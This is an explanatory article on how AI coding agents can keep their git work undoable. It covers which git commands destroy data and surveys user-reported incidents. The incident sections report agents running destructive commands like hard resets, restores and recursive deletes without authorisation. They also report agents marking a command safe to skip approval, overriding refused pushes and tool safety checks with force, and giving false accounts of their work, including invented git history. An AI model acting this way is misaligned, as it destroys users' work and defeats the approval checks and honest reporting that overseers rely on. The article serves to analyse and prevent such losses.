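# Version control discipline in AI coding agents: training them to keep their work undoable

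## What does it mean for a coding agent to keep its work undoable?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading its files, editing them and running commands, sometimes for hours at a stretch. Most software projects use git, a version control program that stores successive states of a project so that developers can compare them, combine them and go back to an earlier one. Version control discipline is the practice of using git so that mistakes are easy to undo. A careful programmer saves before a risky edit, tries out ideas away from the files a colleague is using, and thinks carefully before running one of the few commands that destroy work. A coding agent can do all of this when a user asks, but whether it does so unasked depends on how its developers trained it and on the software they put around it.

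### The model, the harness and the habit

That surrounding software is the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run something, such as a shell command that lists files. If it returns a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message. One user request can lead to hundreds of these steps. The final message is often a single line, and the main result is a set of changed files on the user's machine.

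The model never touches the disk itself. UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, separate three layers. The model picks the next step, the harness checks it against its policy and passes it on, and the operating system executes it. This gives two places to prevent a loss. Training might make the model less likely to request a destructive command, or the harness might refuse to run the command or copy the files first. The slides also cite a test in which one unchanged model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5 after engineers reworked the harness. If a harness can change results that much, it may also be the reason an agent looks careful, and we learn little about the model until someone tests it in a different harness.

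In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and a grader, usually automatic, gives it a score called the reward. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable, so nobody has to write the behaviour down as a rule. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex this way on real coding tasks, partly so that it would run a project's tests repeatedly until they passed (*Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, 2025). But training favours only what the grader checks. If the grader checks only whether the final files pass the tests, a passing rollout with ten well-placed commits gets the same reward as a passing rollout with none.

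"Habit" here means behaviour that appears without an instruction. A habit is hard to confirm because users do not see all the instructions an agent receives. Simon Willison notes in *How coding agents work* that a harness usually opens every conversation with a hidden system prompt, which can run to hundreds of lines. If an agent saves its work because of an instruction in that prompt, the behaviour is not a habit and may well disappear when someone swaps the harness.

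An agent can be skilled at using git when asked and still not use it on its own to keep its work undoable. In *Using Git with coding agents*, Willison writes that all the coding agents are fluent in git, including its advanced features, and he offers prompts for getting them to commit, merge or find lost code. OpenAI's setup instructions for Codex advise users to consider creating git checkpoints, which are saved states they can return to, before and after each task. This advice would be largely redundant if users could count on the agent to create them.

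### The parts of git that matter here

A repository stores a project's recorded states, normally in a hidden directory called `.git` beside the project's files. The working tree is the set of files on disk that people open and edit. Each recorded state is a commit, which contains a snapshot of the project, an author, a date, a message and a link to the commit before it. Git builds the snapshot from the staging area, where a developer first places the versions of files that the next commit should contain.

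An edit passes through three states. It is "modified" while it exists only in the working tree, "staged" once someone has run `git add` on it, and "committed" once it is in the repository. Git's introductory guide presents these states as the main thing for a beginner to remember. They matter because, as the guide explains, a committed snapshot is very hard to lose, while uncommitted changes are easy to lose or mess up. Git does not record a new file until someone adds it (until then the file is "untracked"), and most projects also list files for git to ignore, such as those that hold passwords.

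A branch is a line of development. Git stores it as little more than a name that points to the latest commit and moves forward with each new one, so creating a branch takes almost no time or disk space. But a working tree, as defined in Git's glossary, belongs to just one branch at a time. If an agent switches branches in the user's directory, files can change while the user has them open. The agent can avoid this by working in a separate worktree, an additional working directory on the same repository. According to Git's manual, worktrees allow more than one branch to be checked out at once. Each worktree has its own staging area but shares the stored commits with the others.

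A stash holds uncommitted changes that have been set aside. According to Git's manual, `git stash` saves the local modifications and returns the working tree to the last commit. It leaves out untracked files unless asked to include them. A remote is a copy of the repository somewhere else, often on a hosting service such as GitHub. Pushing sends commits to the remote, where other people can copy them.

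### The discipline, and the two aims behind it

To keep its work undoable, a coding agent should save the current state before a risky step, usually with a commit. It should work apart from the user's files, on its own branch and preferably in its own worktree. It should not discard uncommitted changes or replace commits that others may already have. CSIRO Data School's *Undoing things*, a short lesson from Australia's national science agency, similarly tells human beginners to commit first when in doubt and not to rewrite history they have pushed.

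None of these is enough on its own. A new worktree starts from a commit and lacks the user's uncommitted changes, so an agent that uses one to work on a file the user is halfway through editing will be changing an older version. A commit holds only what existed when it was saved. An agent can also easily erase work unintentionally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that ordinary requests like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can involve commands such as `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` or a forced push, all of which can lose data.

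Version control discipline for a coding agent has two goals, which people tend to discuss as one. The first is to protect changes that somebody else made, whether the user, a colleague or another agent in the same directory. The second is to make the agent's own changes undoable, so that a person who dislikes the result can return to the start or to a good point along the way.

An agent can protect the user's work without keeping its own work recoverable, or the reverse. Suppose it works for four hours on files nobody else has touched and never commits. The user's work is safe, but if the good version was the one from two hours in, it is gone. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) documents this failure on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports with known fixes. In five runs, an agent wrote a fix identical to the reference solution and then spoiled it with a later edit. When the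 researchers reconstructed the five earlier versions, all of them passed the full test suite. A commit at the right moment would have kept each one, but the agent would still have had to identify the good version. The researchers did this by comparing versions with the reference solution, which a working agent does not have. Five runs is also a small number, and the paper presents them as proof that such rescues are possible, with an upper limit of 30 among the runs it classed as near-correct and then corrupted.

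OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex by rewarding rollouts that left a simulated user's edits alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) then describes training in which the agent also has to revert its own changes after a long rollout, while leaving simulated user work in place. To do this, the agent must track which changes are its own, and there is some evidence that models still get this wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports better scores than earlier models on avoiding destructive actions. But when OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue recorded coding sessions from inside the company, it acted as though pre-existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. OpenAI rated nearly all the misbehaviour in that exercise as low in severity. The mistake is still a concern, because an agent trained to revert its own changes could also revert a user's work that it takes for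 its own.

### A refactoring that goes wrong

Suppose a user has spent the morning on a billing program. They have changed `invoice.py` and written a new file, `tax.py`, but haven't committed anything since the evening before. They ask an agent to refactor the project (reorganise the code without changing what it does). The agent edits a dozen files, including `invoice.py`. The tests fail, two attempted repairs make things worse, and the sensible course is to start over.

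An agent without the habit of keeping its work undoable has one clean state to return to, last night's commit, and it runs `git reset --hard`. This erases both its own failed edits and the changes the user made to `invoice.py` that morning, because the edits are in the same file and nothing records who changed which line. The untracked `tax.py` survives unless the agent also runs `git clean`. The tests that passed last night pass again, so a grader that checked only those tests would count this as a successful recovery.

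An agent with the habit begins with two commands:

```
git add -A
git commit -m "Save state before refactoring"
```

When the refactoring fails, the agent commits the failed changes too, then runs `git reset --hard` to return to the saved commit. Apart from ignored files, the project is back to where it was when the user made the request. The agent then runs `git reset HEAD~1`, which removes the saving commit from the branch without changing the files, so the user's work from the morning is uncommitted, as before. Both versions of the story include the dangerous `git reset --hard`, but only in this one had the agent saved the user's work first.

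Committing the broken work before returning to the saved commit keeps a copy of any edits the user made in the meantime. Suppose the user corrected a tax rate in `invoice.py` while the agent was refactoring. The saved commit is older than that correction, so returning to it restores the old rate in the file, and only the commit of the broken work still contains the correction. The agent could have avoided this by refactoring in a separate worktree made from the saved commit.

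### Reversible in principle, recoverable in practice

The loss of the corrected tax rate is reversible in principle, since the repository still holds the rate. Whether the rate is recoverable in practice depends on what the agent saved, whether anyone knows about the loss, and how long the fix takes.

Git's *Undoing Things*, a chapter of the standard handbook, correctly says that people can almost always recover committed work, even from a deleted branch, but will probably never recover work they lost before committing it. Willison's claim that "everything in git can always be undone" is too strong unless "in git" means only work that someone has committed or stashed, which is all that his own advice on finding lost code covers.

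Even committed work can be hard to find again. A talk written up on the blog The Universe of Discourse (2022) describes the repository as a store that people can add to but not remove from. Amending a commit, for instance, writes a new commit and leaves the old one where it was. On this account, people lose only the knowledge of where their work is, but that doesn't much help a user who doesn't know there is anything to look for. CodeRefinery's git lesson, *Undoing and recovering*, gives the same reassurance about committed work but adds that the learner may need to ask Stack Overflow or the local guru.

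Coding agents can make lost work easier or harder to recover. They can serve as the guru. Willison has them search the reflog, git's local record of where its branches have pointed, and reports that users only need to tell them what to find. But the agent's conversation may hold the only record that work was lost. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. That version could leave out details such as the location of a saved commit. A new session starts without the old conversation. An agent that saves the user's work should therefore also tell the user where to find it.

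### What training would have to achieve

The question is whether developers can train a model to do all this by default, and how much that would protect. Agents change more than source files. They also install packages, fill databases and start services, as *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out, and a git diff preserves only the files under version control. Even *AgentRewind* (2026), which is built to restore an agent's workspace to an earlier state, can't undo a network request or a call to an external service. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, lists messages and pushed commits among the things that nobody can un-send. If the agent in the billing example had run a script that rewrote the customer database, its saved commit would restore the script but not the database's earlier contents.

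## What can git bring back, and what does it lose for good?

The saved commit in the billing example could not bring back the customer database because git had never stored the database's contents. Anything git has stored is usually recoverable for at least a couple of weeks, but one command can permanently destroy work that exists only as a file on disk.

### Why a commit outlives its branch

Git's guide to its data model describes three kinds of object that matter here. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the files in a directory, with the ID of each file's blob. A commit holds the ID of a tree and the IDs of its parent commits. Each ID is a hash computed from the object's contents, so an object can't change and keep its ID. Amending a commit therefore creates a new commit and leaves the original intact.

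Git stores branches and other names for commits, which it calls references, separately from the commits themselves. Deleting a branch removes the name, and moving it back to an older commit changes the commit ID it records. The commits stay on disk in both cases.

Git never deletes reachable objects, but it may eventually delete the rest. An object is reachable if git can get to it from a reference or a reflog entry by following commits to their parents and trees, and trees to their blobs. An abandoned commit usually stays reachable through the reflog. Whenever a branch or HEAD (which marks what is currently checked out) moves, git records the commit ID, the time and a short description of what happened.

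Reflog entries expire, though, by default after 90 days, or after 30 days if their commits are no longer reachable from the branch's current tip. Lost commits nearly always fall into the 30-day group. According to Git's configuration documentation, the entries in this group mostly come from amending and rebasing, and most users want them gone sooner. Once no reference or reflog entry leads to an object, garbage collection deletes it if it is more than two weeks old. A lost commit is usually already that old when its reflog entry expires, so it doesn't get an extra two weeks. Contents that never had a reflog entry, such as those of a file someone staged but didn't commit, get only the two weeks.

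These are minimum times, since nothing disappears until git runs its maintenance. Traditional garbage collection starts automatically only when a repository has roughly 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packfiles (compressed bundles of objects). A small project can take months to reach either threshold.

Git 2.54, released in April 2026, made "geometric" the default maintenance strategy. It merges packfiles gradually and does a full garbage collection only when it would have to merge all of them anyway (GitHub, *Highlights from Git 2.54*, 2026). Steinhardt notes in the commit message that introduced the strategy (*builtin/maintenance*, October 2025) that the gradual merging doesn't check reachability, so repositories keep unreachable objects for far longer. But the strategy still expires reflog entries, according to Git's maintenance settings. A commit lost two months ago may therefore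 still be on disk with nothing pointing to it, and someone would have to search the object store to find it.

A user or an agent can also cut all these periods to zero. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a handbook chapter, shows how to purge a large file from a project's history. The recipe rewrites the commits, deletes the reflogs, runs garbage collection and then runs `git prune --expire now`. This removes the file, but it also removes every other abandoned commit in the repository. An agent that follows the recipe because a user asked for a smaller repository can no longer use those commits to undo its earlier mistakes.

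### What each command destroys

Take the billing program again, with a slightly different morning behind it. The repository has three commits, A, B and C. The branch `main` points to B, and the user is on a branch called `new-rates`, which points to C. Commit C changed only `report.py`. Nobody has pushed anything yet. The working tree also contains four files that differ from C or are missing from it:

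- `invoice.py`, a tracked file with edits that the user has not staged
- `tax.py`, a new file that the user has staged with `git add`
- `notes.md`, a new file that the user has never added
- `customers.db`, a local database that the project tells git to ignore

Each row of the table starts from this state. "Not from git" means the user would need a copy from somewhere else, such as a backup or an editor's file history.

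| Command | What disappears | How to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | The edits to `invoice.py`, and the whole of `tax.py` | Edits: not from git. `tax.py`: `git fsck` can find the staged contents, without the file name, for about two weeks after staging |
| `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | The same, and C drops off the branch | C: from the reflog, for about 30 days. The files: as above |
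| `git restore invoice.py` or `git checkout -- invoice.py` | The edits to `invoice.py` | Not from git |
| `git clean -fd` | `notes.md` | Not from git |
| `git clean -xfd` | `notes.md` and `customers.db` | Not from git |
| `git stash`, then `git stash drop` | The edits to `invoice.py`, and `tax.py` | `git fsck --unreachable` can find the stash, for about two weeks after its creation |
| `git commit --amend` | The original version of C | From the reflog, for about 30 days |
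| `git rebase` | The original versions of the rebased commits | From the reflog, for about 30 days |
| `git switch main`, then `git branch -D new-rates` | The branch name, and with it the way to C | From HEAD's reflog, for about 30 days after the switch |
| `git worktree remove --force`, if the files are in a linked worktree | All four files, and the rest of the directory | `tax.py`: as in the first row. Other uncommitted work: not from git. C is still on its branch |

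In the first row, `git reset --hard` deletes `tax.py`, which the user had staged, but leaves `notes.md`, which the user never added. According to Git's manual, the command removes tracked files that are missing from the target commit, and `git add` makes a file tracked. `git add` also stores the file's contents as a blob, which is why `tax.py` can be recovered and the edits to `invoice.py` cannot. Any changes the user made to `tax.py` after staging it are lost too.

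A hard reset can also delete untracked files. According to an older edition of Git's manual, which is more explicit than the current one, git deletes any untracked file that is in the way of a tracked file the reset has to write. The agent could lose `notes.md` this way if it reset to an old commit that contained a file of the same name.

`git restore` discards edits only in the file it names, but it discards them just as permanently. By default it copies the version in the staging area over the one on disk. If the user had staged `invoice.py` at ten o'clock and kept editing, the command would bring back the ten o'clock version. In the example, nothing newer than C is staged, so the command erases the whole morning's edits.

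`git clean` deletes files that git has never stored, so git can't recover them. The `-x` option, which Git's manual suggests for removing build products, makes it delete ignored files too. But an ignored file isn't necessarily disposable. `git clean -xfd` deletes compiled code, which projects ignore because anyone can rebuild it, and it also deletes local databases and password files, which projects ignore because they shouldn't be in a shared repository.

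A stash is a commit, so a dropped stash is easier to recover than a cleaned file. It is still harder to recover than an ordinary commit, because the list of stashes is a reflog and dropping a stash deletes its entry. Git's manual gives a `git fsck` command for this case, which lists unreachable commits. Git also prints the stash's ID when dropping it, so the quickest way to recover the stash may be to find that ID in the agent's terminal output. Git's maintenance can delete unreachable objects two weeks after they were written, so it could delete an old stash soon after the drop. A plain stash leaves `notes.md` and `customers.db` where they are, and only `--all` stashes both.

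Amending and rebasing pose little danger to files on disk. In the example, `git commit --amend` would add the staged `tax.py` to the new version of C and leave the other files alone. `git rebase` would normally not start until the user had committed or stashed the changes to tracked files. In each case, the user loses an earlier version of a commit. To recover it, the handbook uses `git reflog` to find the old ID and `git branch recover-branch <id>` to give the commit a name again. If the reflog is gone, `git fsck --full` lists the commit as "dangling".

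Deleting a branch can be riskier than its row in the table suggests. Git deletes the branch's own reflog too, leaving only HEAD's reflog, which has an entry only if someone had the branch checked out in that directory. The 30 days run from the date of that entry, not from the deletion. If a user asks an agent to tidy up old branches and it deletes one the user last worked on two months ago, the entries that lead to the branch's last commit are already past the limit. Git's next maintenance run can then delete both the entries and the commit.

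According to Git's manual, `git worktree remove` only removes clean worktrees, those with no untracked files and no modified tracked files, unless someone adds `--force`. Ignored files don't count, so even without `--force` the command will delete an ignored `customers.db` in a clean worktree. It also deletes the worktree's own HEAD reflog. Commits on a branch survive, but if an agent committed without being on a branch, only `git fsck` can find those commits.

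### The same reset after a commit

Now suppose the agent runs `git add -A` and `git commit` before it starts. The new commit, D, contains the edits to `invoice.py` and all of `tax.py` and `notes.md`. If the agent's refactoring fails, `git reset --hard` restores all three files as they were when the agent committed them. Without D, the same command would have destroyed one morning's edits and deleted a file.

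If the agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~1` instead, to get rid of D as well, all three sets of changes disappear from the disk. That includes `notes.md`, which would have survived as an untracked file, but D made it a tracked one. D is still in the reflog, though, and `git reset --hard HEAD@{1}` restores everything. Committing first turns a permanent loss into one that somebody can reverse within about 30 days, if they know it happened.

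How much the commit protects depends on how the agent makes it. A plain `git commit` records only what is staged, so it would save `tax.py` but leave the edits to `invoice.py` unprotected. `git commit -a` also includes changes to tracked files, which covers `invoice.py` but not the untracked `notes.md`. The later reset wouldn't touch `notes.md`, but if the agent had edited or deleted that file during the refactoring, git would have no earlier version to restore.

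None of these commits includes `customers.db`. A hard reset normally leaves ignored files unchanged, so it doesn't repair them. The agent could force git to add the database, but every later clone would include a copy, even if someone removed it in the next commit. For one local file, an ordinary copy outside the project is better.

### Forced pushes

Unlike the commands so far, a push changes a repository that other people use. Git normally accepts a push to an existing branch only if the commit now at its tip is an ancestor of the new one, so the push can add commits but can't remove any. Amending or rebasing commits that are already on the remote breaks this condition, because the new commits replace the old ones instead of building on them. `git push --force` turns the check off.

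Suppose the user pushes `new-rates`, with C at its tip, before the agent has saved anything. A colleague then adds a commit E on top of C and pushes it. Without fetching E, the agent amends C, and when an ordinary push fails, it forces the push. The remote's `new-rates` now points to the amended commit, and E is no longer in that branch's history.

E can't be recovered from the agent's clone because it was never there. The colleague's clone still has it, as does the clone of anyone who fetched in the meantime. The server may keep the objects for a while, but Git does not share reflogs between repositories, and a server's copy normally has no reflog unless an administrator turns it on. The simplest repair is to tell the colleague, who can restore the branch from their own clone. If E came from a temporary cloud machine that no longer exists, the hosting company may have to look for the only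 remaining copy.

A forced push can also overwrite branches that the person running it didn't mean to change. According to Git's manual, `--force` applies to every branch in the push, and some configurations push several at once. Putting a `+` before a branch's name, instead of using `--force`, limits the force to that branch.

People usually recommend `--force-with-lease` instead of `--force`. The user's repository has a remote-tracking branch, which records where the remote's branch was at the last fetch or push. With `--force-with-lease`, git allows the push only if the remote's branch still matches that record. In the example, the remote-tracking branch is at C but the remote has moved on to E, so git refuses the push and the colleague's work is safe.

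This check stops working if something fetches in the background. A fetch updates the record to E, so the record matches the remote and the push overwrites a commit that nobody on the user's side has looked at. *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"*, a 2017 message to git's developers, reported that the editor Visual Studio Code fetched every three minutes by default, which made the option little better than `--force`. A coding agent also defeats the check if it runs `git fetch` to be careful and then pushes without comparing the two histories. The fetch did download E, though, so the remote-tracking branch's reflog in the user's repository still lists it.

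The agent can add `--force-if-includes`, which makes git also check that the local branch has at some point included the fetched commit. In the example, it has not. The agent can instead name the exact commit it expects to replace, as in `--force-with-lease=new-rates:<id of C>`, so that no fetch can alter the comparison. The manual describes the other forms of this option as still experimental. Both remedies depend on the agent choosing them, and a plain `--force` overrides the lease. A server with `receive.denyNonFastForwards` enabled rejects non-fast-forward pushes whatever options the agent uses.

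### Safer ways to do the same things

`git revert` is the safer way to undo a commit that other people may already have. It adds a new commit that reverses the changes and leaves the existing history as it was, so nobody needs to force-push. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?*, a blog post for people who work with coding agents, recommends reverting anything shared, resetting only what is local, and assuming a commit is shared when unsure.

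To revert a merge commit, the agent has to specify which parent to keep, usually with `-m 1`. If the team later fixes the merged branch and merges it again, git treats the old commits as already merged and brings in only the new ones, so the feature comes back incomplete. The team can avoid this by reverting the revert first. If an agent's `git add -A` has included a password in a commit, reverting that commit leaves the password in the history, where anyone with a copy of the repository can read it, so the owner has to change the password.

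For local commits, `git reset --keep` can replace `git reset --hard` when the aim is to move a branch back. In the example, `git reset --keep HEAD~1` takes C off the branch, restores the older `report.py`, and keeps the user's edits to `invoice.py`. It also leaves `tax.py` on disk but unstages it. If C had changed `invoice.py` too, git would refuse the reset, because restoring the old file would overwrite the user's edits. People often run a hard reset to clear failed edits off the disk, which `--keep` is designed not to do, so another blog post, *Git: avoid reset --hard, use reset --keep instead*, goes a little too far in recommending it as the general replacement. An agent that needs to clear failed edits should commit or stash the files before running a hard reset.

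Several of the other commands have safer versions. `git clean -n` lists what git would delete without deleting anything. `git branch -d`, with a lowercase d, refuses to delete a branch that git does not consider merged. A tag, which is a fixed name for a commit, protects a known good state from expiry for as long as the tag exists. Git 2.54 added an experimental `git history` command for small repairs to history. It can reword a commit message or split a commit without touching the files on disk, but it still replaces the commits, so the advice about shared history applies to it too.

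### Can everything in git be undone?

Willison's remark that "everything in git can always be undone" comes from a discussion of ways to merge branches, where it is close to true. Merging combines commits, git generally refuses to start a merge that would overwrite uncommitted changes, and the reflog keeps the state before the merge. But undoing a merge can still lose uncommitted work. If a user pulls in a colleague's commits while holding unrelated uncommitted edits, running `git reset --hard ORIG_HEAD` afterwards removes the merge and discards those edits, whereas `git reset --merge ORIG_HEAD` removes the merge and keeps them.

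The table shows that the remark is true of amending and rebasing, and usually of deleting a branch, but not of git in general. Git can't bring back what `git restore` or either form of `git clean` destroys, or the unstaged edits lost in a hard reset or a forced worktree removal. Staged files and dropped stashes are in between, since git may have the contents for a couple of weeks but keeps no ordinary record of where they are.

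Even committed work can't always be recovered. Someone must still have a repository that contains the commit, and they must look for the commit before its reflog entry expires and maintenance deletes it. A user who tells an agent to experiment freely because git can undo anything is relying on the agent to commit its work first.

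## How do coding agents lose people's work in practice?

Users of the main coding agents have posted many accounts of an agent destroying uncommitted work, and a few situations recur. Most of the accounts are on the vendors' own forums, and they range from a few angry lines to a full set of logs.

### Misread requests

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user asked for the syntax to fix a colleague's git problem. The agent gave a `git fetch` command, then ran the hard reset in the user's own project, which erased hours of uncommitted edits. The user had turned on auto-run, which lets the agent run commands without approval. Git had no copy of the edits, but Cursor keeps a separate timeline of each file, and the user recovered everything from it in half an hour.

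*Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox* describes a user who pasted the output of `git status` and told the agent not to commit some of the files. The agent ran `git restore` on those files, which deleted the changes, when it only had to leave them out of the commit. The user permanently lost several new entries in a bibliography file. A Cursor employee looked at the user's screenshot, confirmed that the agent had run the command, and called this a known issue.

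*Codex overwrote months of my local project work* describes the largest loss among these reports. The user gave Codex a link to the public copy of a project, warned that it was out of date, and asked whether Codex could update from it or use it. Codex copied the old version over the newer local one. People often mean "Can you use this?" as a request, so Codex may have been right to act but misunderstood which copy should replace the other. The user searched the reflog, the stash, git's lost objects, the editor's history and the disk, and found nothing useful. The clone's `.git` directory may have replaced the user's own, which would have removed the reflog and any local commits, but nobody has confirmed this.

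### Repairs and clean-ups that go too far

In the billing example, an agent resets its own failed edits and discards the user's with them. *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics* describes a close match involving Google's coding agent, Antigravity. When the user asked whether it had run git commands without permission, the agent replied that it had used `git checkout` to undo its own bad code quickly, and that this had destroyed the user's uncommitted work in three files. It also said that it had marked the command `SafeToAutoRun`, which skips the approval prompt. If the harness does work that way, the prompt offers little protection here, because a model that wrongly believes a command is safe will also label it safe. The agent offered to rewrite the lost code from diffs in its conversation, and the user asked about a refund.

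The first destructive command need not involve git at all. _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, reports a batch edit equivalent to this line:

```
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

Python evaluates `open(path, "w")` first, which empties the file before the inner `open` can read it. The command emptied or nearly emptied many of about 54 source files. The project's last successful build was before the edit, so it didn't test the result. Antigravity's undo button had no visible effect, so the user had to restore the files from git and lost any changes they hadn't committed.

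Agents can also damage committed work while trying to repair mistakes. In Karakun's *coding agent pushed deletion to main* (2026), Claude Code tried to revert its own bad commits from clones that lacked the earlier history. This emptied two main branches, which the agent later restored. In a later session, git refused a `--force-with-lease` push, and the agent immediately retried with plain `--force`. The second push happened to overwrite only the agent's own earlier commit.

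When an agent cleans up, its command can delete more than it meant to. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes an agent in Antigravity admitting that it tried to delete one conflicting folder but instead deleted the entire web app directory with Windows' recursive delete command.

*How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a case where the agent took a precaution and still lost work. The user asked Claude Code to remove a file from the project's whole history. The agent created a backup branch, then ran `git filter-repo`, a separate tool for rewriting history, and added `--force` when the tool's safety check stopped it. The tool rewrote every branch, including the backup, and then ran garbage collection. Only 7 of about 32 commits remained, and the user had never pushed the project anywhere.

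A backup branch would have been enough for an ordinary rebase, which moves only one branch, but here the agent needed a copy outside the repository. An agent trained to save before every risky step could still lose everything if it doesn't know what the next command can affect.

The user rebuilt the files in a few hours from Claude Code's logs, which record the files it writes and the commands it runs. The user then spent three days writing a tool that replays the logs to rebuild the commits as well. In tests on three projects, the tool succeeded in eight of nine runs, but it works only for projects that Claude Code wrote from start to finish.

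### Several agents in one directory

An agent can start subagents, which are additional model sessions, to do parts of a job. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a Cursor user with many uncommitted changes asked for a large refactoring and told the agent not to stop until it finished. The agent started several subagents in the same directory, and they overwrote one another's edits. The attempts to repair this reportedly included `git reset --hard` and a cleanup like `git clean`, which destroyed earlier uncommitted work and some policy files that the user had never committed. The agent then began recreating the lost work without telling the user to stop and save. A Cursor employee blamed the combination of auto-run and subagents sharing a working tree with no division of files between them.

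Sharing a directory can also cause trouble when every commit looks harmless. *claude code ate my repo* describes ten Claude Code sessions running on one repository with the same staging area. Hooks, which are scripts that run automatically, staged every file Claude edited and committed whatever was staged when a session ended. According to the author, two sessions collided and the staging area briefly disappeared. The next `git add` created a new one containing a single file, so the automatic commit recorded all the other files, more than 870, as deleted. Another script then wrote a commit message describing the removal of "archived logs and obsolete project files".

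The author restored everything easily because the files were still on disk and in the parent commit. But a person skimming the history would probably have missed the commit message. Frequent commits made the recovery possible, though an unchecked commit had also caused the accident.

The table details the cases of lost or deleted files and commits. Version numbers and model names show roughly when they happened.

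| Situation | Tool and model | Command | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about git syntax | Cursor 0.48.8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a 2025 model) | `git reset --hard origin/main` | Hours of uncommitted edits | Full, from the editor's timeline |
| Instruction not to commit some files | Cursor 2.3.35, automatic choice of model | `git restore` | Uncommitted bibliography entries | None |
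| Update from an outdated repository | Codex | Clone or copy over the local project | Months of local work | None |
| Undoing the agent's own bad edit | Antigravity | `git checkout` | Uncommitted work in three files | Agent offered its diffs, outcome unknown |
| Batch edit | Antigravity | Python script, then a restore from git | About 54 files affected | Committed versions only |
| Deleting one folder | Antigravity, Claude | `rd /s /q` | A web app directory, a week's work | Unknown |
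| Removing a file from history | Claude Code | `git filter-repo --force` | About 25 commits | Rebuilt from session logs |
| Parallel subagents | Cursor 3.13.10 (built 23 July 2026), Grok 4.5 | `git reset --hard` and a cleanup | Uncommitted work and never-committed files | Partial, by writing it again |
| Ten sessions, one staging area | Claude Code | Automatic `git commit` | More than 870 files from the latest commit | Full, from the parent commit |

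Git restored only what someone had committed. The other recoveries came from copies that the editor or the harness had made for other purposes, and users can't count on those being complete.

### Did the agent do it?

On 29 March 2026, mthwsjc_ (2026) posted issue 40710 from Claude Code's GitHub tracker to the discussion site Hacker News, under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*. According to the issue, Claude Code itself was fetching from the remote and hard-resetting the user's project every ten minutes.

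Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, repeated the accusation the next day with evidence that looked strong: more than 95 reflog entries at exact ten-minute intervals, a live test in which an edited file reverted on schedule, lock files that appeared in `.git` at the moment of each reset, and process monitoring that showed only Claude Code touching the repository.

A commenter named Jarred replied on Hacker News that Claude Code contained no code that ran this command, and suggested that the user had scheduled a recurring prompt. That suggestion was also wrong. The person who had filed the issue later updated it to say that the cause was a tool they had built and were running locally for testing. The tool was configured to use the same directory, which it reset each time it checked the remote.

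None of the evidence had identified the program responsible. A reflog entry doesn't show which program moved HEAD, and the live test would have had the same result with any program that reset the directory on a timer. The process monitor may have missed the git commands because it checked only every tenth of a second and git commands can finish faster than that, as another commenter suggested at the time. Zhang, in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset*, reports that the tool used GitPython, a library for controlling git, and suggests that such libraries escape notice because they don't start the git program. That explanation is less likely, because GitPython does start git for a reset.

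A day before that post, a Cursor user had a similar, still unexplained experience. *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (2026) describes a session of about two and a half hours on 28 March. At 22:05:10, something stashed the changes to 45 files, and a second later the reflog recorded a reset. A plain `git stash` does both, so a single command may have been responsible.

According to the logs, the agent was only reading and searching files at the time. The editor's git extension didn't record a stash either. It showed uncommitted changes at 22:05:07 and a clean working tree at 22:05:12. The user suspected that Cursor had stashed the files while shortening the conversation, so they filled a new conversation until Cursor shortened that one too, but no stash appeared. Cursor's staff said that checkpoints, the editor's own saved states, don't use git. They suspected a bug in one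 of the editor's internal operations but hadn't found it when the discussion ended.

The changes were recoverable because `git fsck` still found the stash's commit, even though someone had dropped the stash before the team realised they needed it. If the staff are right, training the model would not have prevented the incident, because the model never requested the command. The diagnosis depends partly on Cursor's agent, which collected most of the evidence for the user, but the agent quoted timestamps and commit IDs that a person could check.

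An agent's apology is much weaker evidence. The agent in the Antigravity checkout case can see earlier commands in its conversation, so it may well be right about which one it ran. But it generated its explanation, that it "wrongly assumed it was safe", after an angry user asked what it had done, and nothing in the post shows that this assumption was the cause. Saw_Moe's agent wrote that the delete command "went rogue", which doesn't explain what went wrong.

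Agents also make false statements about their work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) classifies safety failures that users reported on GitHub. In 86 reports, the agent claimed without support that it had done or investigated something. In 53, it produced false evidence, in one case inventing a git history that attributed its changes to something else. Anyone investigating a loss should therefore start with the commands and outputs that the harness logged, and use the agent's account only as a guide to where to look.

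### How common are these losses?

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 coding tools and models, had three language models pick out 789 candidates, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations, meaning irreversible commands that deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. In total, 170 of the 547 failures led to some kind of data loss. They rated the severity of 326 failures as high or critical. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, the product of 23 days' work.

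About a quarter of the confirmed failures were destructive operations. This share doesn't measure how often such operations happen in ordinary use, because people open issues when something has gone wrong, and more readily when it has gone badly wrong. The count could also be too low, since the researchers reviewed by hand only the issues that language models had selected.

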